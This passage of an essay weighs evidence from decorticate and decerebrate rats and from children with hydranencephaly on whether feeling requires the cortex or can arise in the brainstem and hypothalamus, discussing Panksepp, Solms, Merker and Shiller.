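Panksepp points out that people with dementia typically keep their emotional responses better than their cognitive abilities. He also cites a brain-imaging study by Antonio Damasio and others in which people recalled sad, happy, angry and frightening episodes from their own lives. Blood flow rose mainly in subcortical regions and fell mainly in the neocortex. But Panksepp dismisses imaging evidence for the opposite view because it shows only correlations, and this study has the same limitation. The participants also had a working cortex, which they presumably needed to recall the episodes.

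Solms developed the view with Panksepp and then in his book *The Hidden Spring* (2021). He argues that the upper brainstem generates consciousness, whose basic form is feeling, and that the cortex supplies much of what people are conscious of. The body regulates blood pressure, and usually breathing, without feeling. But someone in a smoke-filled room feels an urgent need for air, and this feeling guides them when no automatic response will do. Solms thinks that needs such as air, food and safety differ in kind, so the brain can't add them into a single total and has to decide which matters most. Like Merker, he places this decision in the midbrain.

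Solms also has an integration requirement, similar to Klein and Barron's argument about the bee that needs both nectar and pollen. A severed spinal cord that only keeps a leg away from a shock would not meet this requirement. A program with several competing needs might, and Solms proposes to test his theory by trying to build an artificial agent that feels.

### Rats without a cortex

The cortex is only the outer part of the telencephalon, which also includes the basal ganglia, the hippocampus and the amygdala. The thalamus and hypothalamus lie below the telencephalon and also belong to the forebrain. Researchers often call any animal that has lost its cerebral hemispheres "decerebrate", but whether the hypothalamus remained matters a great deal to this dispute.

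| What experimenters removed | What remained above the brainstem | Examples of what the rats could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus | Play, mate, learn to escape from water |
| Telencephalon | Thalamus, hypothalamus | Learn for stimulation of the hypothalamus |
| Telencephalon and thalamus | Hypothalamus | Learn to hold back a punished movement |
| Whole forebrain | Nothing | Flee, attack, lick a wound |

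Rats cope surprisingly well without a cortex. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* (Shiller 2022) summarises experiments mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s. Decorticate rats can find their way by landmarks, solve simple problems and learn to avoid painful stimuli. But they have poor control of the tongue and jaws, don't hoard food, care less well for their young and struggle with harder tasks.

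Decorticate rats also keep much of their social behaviour. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues, in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, found that when two decorticate rats played together, they pinned each other about half as often as usual, and for less time. Otherwise their play looked normal and was just as vigorous. Whishaw and Kolb (1985), in *The Mating Movements of Male Decorticate Rats*, report that decorticate males mated normally in many respects, though their success depended heavily on the female controlling the approaches.

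In another experiment by Kolb and Whishaw, decorticate rats quickly learned to avoid a source of shocks but didn't bury it in sawdust the way intact rats commonly do. Not burying it could mean that the shock no longer bothered the rats, but they did avoid its source, and Whishaw suggests that they may just have found burying physically difficult.

In reply to Shiller, Adam Shriver pointed to studies in which damage to particular areas of cortex, such as the anterior cingulate, impaired the way mammals respond to pain. Shiller finds it perplexing that losing one area should impair a response that survives the loss of the whole cortex, and he says this makes him wary of the decortication studies. But he suggests an explanation based on Merker's work. Destroying the visual cortex on one side of an animal's brain causes deficits, and then damaging the superior colliculus on the other side can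 partly reverse them. The first injury seems to unbalance the brain, and the second partly restores the balance. Similarly, a partly damaged cortex might override a midbrain that could respond well to pain by itself.

If this is right, studies of partial damage can't show that a cortical area produces pain, because the animal may fail to respond for another reason. It also means that removing the cortex may not reveal what the midbrain was doing in the intact animal, since the midbrain may work differently without it.

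### Rats without a telencephalon

Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed still more of the brain. In 1973 they reported operant conditioning in "forebrain ablated rats", using electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus as the reward, and they described such learning again in *The thalamic rat* (1974). The rats had evidently kept some of the forebrain, since the hypothalamus is part of it. Panksepp cites the 1973 experiment as evidence that self-stimulation survives removal of the neocortex at birth, but the paper's title implies a larger loss.

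This is the most direct evidence that the reward in Olds's experiments doesn't depend on the cortex. The current can still change what a rat does without the cortex, which is a problem for the view that the cortex must first turn the signal into a reward. But current in the hypothalamus can also make an animal more active, so the experiments are evidence of learning only to the extent that they ruled out excitement.

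The result was different in *Swimming escape learning in rats with telencephalic lesions* (1989), where rats could escape from a tank of water by climbing onto a platform. Rats that had lost the neocortex on one or both sides learned to do this, as did rats that had lost the telencephalon on one side. Rats that had lost the whole telencephalon did not.

Mason and Lavery describe the rats that failed to learn as decerebrate, and point out that the decorticate rats had kept the thalamus. But a rat that has lost only its telencephalon has also kept the thalamus and hypothalamus. The experimenters concluded that the rats needed one intact hemisphere. Yet rats that had lost the neocortex on both sides also learned, so the important difference probably lies deeper in the hemispheres, perhaps in the basal ganglia, which help select actions.

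The experiment therefore shows that losing the telencephalon impairs a fairly flexible kind of escape learning more than losing the neocortex does. It doesn't compare an animal that has Merker's system, which links the hypothalamus and midbrain, with one that lacks it. A single task is also weak evidence about feeling, because a rat might find the water very unpleasant and still be unable to learn that climbing ends it.

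Rats can learn avoidance with even less of the forebrain. A rat placed head-down on a slope normally turns to face uphill, but intact rats soon stop turning if each turn brings a shock to the tail. Tomaz, Faria and colleagues report in *Modelos neurobiológicos no estudo dos processos de aprendizagem* that rats could still learn this in a single trial after losing all of the forebrain except the hypothalamus. The shock is a reinforcer in Rolls's sense, though it only suppresses a movement that rats make without training. This is closer to what a severed spinal cord can learn than to learning to press a lever.

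Mason and Lavery count such rats as decerebrate and use them to argue that simple instrumental learning doesn't require feeling. Someone who follows Merker or Solms can reply that the rats kept the hypothalamus and may have felt the shocks. The same reply applies to the pigeons that learned to peck according to whether a light signalled food, because the papers on them describe birds that lacked a telencephalon but not the whole forebrain. Mason and Lavery can still cite simple instrumental learning in the spinal cord, but their evidence that pecking for food can happen without feeling becomes much weaker.

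### Animals without a forebrain

Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, compared 12 intact rats, 10 decerebrate rats and 10 "thalamic" rats, which had kept the thalamus. On their own, the decerebrate rats did almost nothing except groom. But pinching their tails, picking them up or squirting water on their fur often made them run, jump and climb with good coordination, and they were easier to provoke to attack than the other rats.

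Although the thalamic rats kept more of the brain than the decerebrate rats, they did not always behave more normally. They moved and explored more like intact rats, but their grooming was misdirected and ineffective, while the decerebrate rats kept their fur in order. The decerebrate rats also reacted to tastes much as intact rats do, whereas the thalamic rats reacted to every taste as intact rats react to bitter quinine. If these reactions are signs of liking and disliking, as researchers often take them to be, a rat might lose the ability to like sugar when it loses its telencephalon and regain it when it also loses its thalamus and hypothalamus. It seems more likely that the reactions are a poor guide to feeling in injured animals.

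Mason and Lavery also report that decerebrate rats take in more sugar water when they are hungry, so the brainstem can adjust a response to a bodily need without the hypothalamus. In other experiments they describe, decerebrate cats learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not, and then learned the reverse. Decerebrate guinea pigs can learn by trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the two stimuli. But the cats learned slowly and nothing suggests that the guinea pigs learned the length of the gap, so neither result meets the more demanding standard that Birch sets for signs of conscious perception.

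The reactions of decerebrate rats to injury are the most disturbing evidence. The rats cry out, turn to the injured place, lick or bite it, and try to escape or attack. As soon as the painful stimulus stops, they go back to grooming or sitting still. Clifford Woolf, who described this in 1984, noted that intact rats instead lick the injury for a long time, keep still and avoid the experimenter.

Woolf's contrast shows that decerebrate rats lack the lasting effects of an injury, such as wariness of the person who caused it, but not that they feel nothing while it is happening. The feelings people report during stimulation of the periaqueductal grey are similarly brief, which Panksepp attributes to a lack of thoughts to sustain them. An animal that could feel but not brood might behave just as Woolf's rats did. A circuit that felt nothing could also start and stop with the stimulus, so the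 timing fits either view.

Morphine reduces the tail-withdrawal reflex in decerebrate rats, but Matthies and Franklin reported in 1992 that it did not reduce their response to formalin, an irritant injected under the skin. If the morphine acted on a feeling, one might expect it to reduce both. But in intact animals morphine may relieve lasting pain partly through the forebrain, so this result doesn't show that the decerebrate rats felt nothing.

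The names researchers give these reactions don't show whether the animals feel anything. According to Panksepp, the physiologist Walter Hess used the term "sham rage" for attacks he provoked by stimulating a cat's hypothalamus. Hess later said he had chosen the term so that behaviourists would not dismiss his work, and that he believed the cats were really angry.

### Children born without most of the cortex

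In hydranencephaly, fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth, usually after their blood supply is interrupted. The brainstem and often much of the thalamus survive. Merker spent a week with five families whose children, aged ten months to five years, had the condition.

He reports that the children were awake and often alert. They smiled, laughed, fussed, cried and arched their backs. They responded differently to familiar people and had favourite toys and tunes. An adult who knew a child well could play a game that took the child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or worked a switch that turned on a favourite toy, and they looked pleased when it worked.

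These children resemble the rats that press levers for current, because they seem to press the switches for the sake of what follows. But Merker reports an observation rather than an experiment, and a child who enjoys music and moves about while it plays might press the switch more often without having learned anything. Researchers could test this with a yoked toy. If the children pressed more when the switch controlled the toy than when it didn't, they would have learned from the consequence, and if they had not made the movement before, their learning would look operant.

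Sceptics point out that children with hydranencephaly usually have some cortex left, which might produce whatever they feel. Merker answers that this cortex is often damaged and doesn't match the children's abilities. It tends to be in areas that deal with vision, yet the children usually respond better to sound. The remaining cortex therefore probably doesn't explain everything they do, but it could still contribute.

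Coenen distinguishes wakefulness from experience, and on that distinction a child's alertness may show only that the brainstem keeps the child awake. This is a fair explanation of open eyes and responses to noise. It is much less convincing when a child laughs at one tune and not another, although decerebrate animals also make sounds that seem emotional.

The brainstem might also have taken on new functions because the cortex was missing from the start. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and others described children with similar abilities and suggested that a developing brain can reorganise in this way. If so, the children might feel while an adult who lost the cortex would not. Shiller writes that severe damage to the human cortex destroys all signs of awareness, which is hard to reconcile with Merker's account unless the timing of the damage matters. In rats the timing seems to matter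 much less, since Kolb and Whishaw found that removing the cortex in infancy and in adulthood caused comparable losses.

Many people find it very hard to watch these children and doubt that they feel. But that judgement is based on the children's behaviour, and they can't report anything that would confirm it. Denying that they feel because they lack a cortex would take much stronger evidence that feeling requires one than anyone has.

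### A line below the hypothalamus

Someone who accepts Merker's or Solms's theory can say that integration between the midbrain and hypothalamus is enough for feeling. Animals that have lost only the telencephalon or thalamus would then feel, but animals that have lost the whole forebrain would not. Decorticate rats and children with hydranencephaly would count as feeling, and a severed spinal cord would not. Decerebrate rats probably wouldn't either on Merker's version, but Solms could find it harder to exclude them, since much of the midbrain system he relies on survives.

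Decerebrate rats support this line to some extent, because they hardly do anything until provoked and so don't seem to be choosing between needs. But a hungry decerebrate rat does respond more to sugar. The experiment on escape from water doesn't help, because the two groups it separates both kept the hypothalamus.

Shiller thinks that Merker's evidence is more evocative than substantial. On Merker's view, the cortex would determine what an experience is like, while midbrain activity would make it conscious. Shiller thinks this division of labour needs far more evidence. Solms divides the work in a similar way, so the objection applies to him too. He can point out that very small injuries to the upper brainstem can cause a coma, but neither this nor Penfield and Jasper's operations show that the upper brainstem is enough for consciousness.

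Blindsight raises another difficulty. In people with the condition, the superior colliculus still guides some movements, and most researchers conclude that it does so unconsciously. Merker could answer that the midbrain lacks signals it normally gets from the visual cortex, and Solms could add that feeling doesn't depend on sight. Both answers are reasonable, but accepting either means giving up the simplest argument for midbrain experience, which is that the midbrain guides behaviour.

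A better test would give the same task to rats at every level. Experimenters could stimulate the periaqueductal grey, which even a decerebrate rat has, whenever the rat failed to make some arbitrary movement, with yoked rats as controls. If rats learned with a hypothalamus and failed without one, the line would mark a real change in ability. If decerebrate rats also learned, the line would lose most of its behavioural support. A failure would be harder to interpret because, as Mason and Lavery note, an animal that rarely moves of its own accord is difficult to train.

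### Broadcast without a cortex

A defender of global broadcast could keep the theory but drop the claim that the workspace has to be in the cortex. A decorticate rat that finds its way by landmarks, avoids a source of shocks and plays with another rat seems to use sensory information for many purposes. The thalamus and basal ganglia might distribute enough of that information to serve as a workspace.

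Placing the global workspace outside the cortex would draw the line for feeling higher than Merker's theory does, perhaps between decorticate rats and rats without a telencephalon. The water-escape results give this modest support, since only the decorticate rats could use what they had learned about the platform to get out. But the main evidence for global broadcast is that conscious sight in people goes with widespread activity in the cortex. A theory that moves the workspace elsewhere therefore loses much of the evidence that broadcasting makes information conscious.

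The devaluation test could show whether a decorticate rat's brain shares information widely. Suppose the food the rat had worked for made it ill, and it tasted the food again before returning to the lever. If the rat then pressed less, approached the food less and licked it less eagerly, one event would have changed several kinds of behaviour. If it refused the food but pressed as often as before, the information would have affected its eating but not its learned actions. That would be evidence against a workspace, but not evidence that the rat lacked disgust.

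### Feeling without integration

A third possibility is that raw feeling needs no integration, and that a fear circuit feels like something whenever it is active, whatever it is connected to. Feeling could then survive in a decerebrate rat, which still has its periaqueductal grey. But the spinal cord also contains active circuits that respond to harm. If a circuit doesn't need to combine signals or guide the whole animal in order to feel, a spinal circuit's small size and isolation are no reason to say that it feels nothing.

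Panksepp could answer that the spinal cord lacks the right circuits, since people report strong feelings when the periaqueductal grey is electrically stimulated and none from below a complete spinal injury. But only the periaqueductal grey is still connected to the parts of the brain that produce speech, so the comparison doesn't show whether either could produce feeling by itself.

The defender could also point to the difference in behaviour. A decerebrate rat cries out, turns to its wound and attacks, while the cord only moves a leg or strengthens a reflex. This difference is a reason to draw the line between the midbrain and the cord. But it is a difference in how many responses the midbrain can coordinate, so anyone who relies on it has reintroduced an integration requirement. Without one, the defender needs some other property that the midbrain's emotional circuits have and the cord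 lacks. Finding such a property in the human midbrain and showing that feelings vary with it would support his view. Finding the same property in the lower cord would reopen the possibility that the cord feels.

### No evidence without a cortex

Sceptics can say that the dispute goes beyond the evidence, because every report of feeling comes from someone with a cortex. When electrical stimulation of a person's midbrain produces fear, the midbrain may only have triggered a feeling that arises higher in the brain. Subcortical feeling is therefore unproven, but not ruled out. A person whose cortex no longer receives signals from the midbrain could not report any feeling that arose in the midbrain.

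Some sceptics go further and hold that feeling requires a cortex. The experiments on rats give this little support, because decorticate and intact rats behave similarly. If only the intact rat feels, then feeling makes little difference to finding food, playing or avoiding shocks. Shiller sets out an argument that accepts this similarity. The cortex is essential to consciousness in people, but rats don't need theirs for most of the behaviour we take as a sign of consciousness, so perhaps intact rats aren't conscious either. The rat that presses a lever for electric current would then be another case of reinforcement without feeling.

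Shiller also describes two other possibilities. Consciousness might have arisen in the midbrain and then again in the cortex as our ancestors' cortex took over more of perception and action, as it took over most visual processing from the superior colliculus. Or people might have both kinds, with some experiences in the midbrain that the rest of the brain can't remember or report. He concludes that the studies of decorticate rats count against the popular view that mammals are generally conscious and other vertebrates are not, and that either fewer or more animals feel than that view implies. His reasoning is sound if the behaviour he describes is good evidence of feeling. A defender of the popular view could say that it isn't, and that the cortex gives intact rats feelings whose effects these tests don't measure.

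Experimenters could look for such effects by training rats to report with levers whether a drug has made them anxious, as in the PTZ experiments, and then removing the cortex. If the rats still chose correctly, they could detect the state and act on it in an arbitrary way without a cortex. If they failed, they might have forgotten the task or be unable to do it, so the experimenters would also need to train some rats after the operation and test them with a signal from outside the body, such as a tone.

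Evidence from people can rule out particular parts of the cortex as necessary for feeling. Damasio and others described a man who had lost the insula on both sides, an area that many researchers connect with bodily feeling, and who still reported pain and pleasure. His case counts against a theory that puts all feeling in the insula, but he could report his feelings because much of his cortex was intact. Someone whose whole cortex had stopped working for a few minutes couldn't say what they felt at the time, and might not remember it afterwards.
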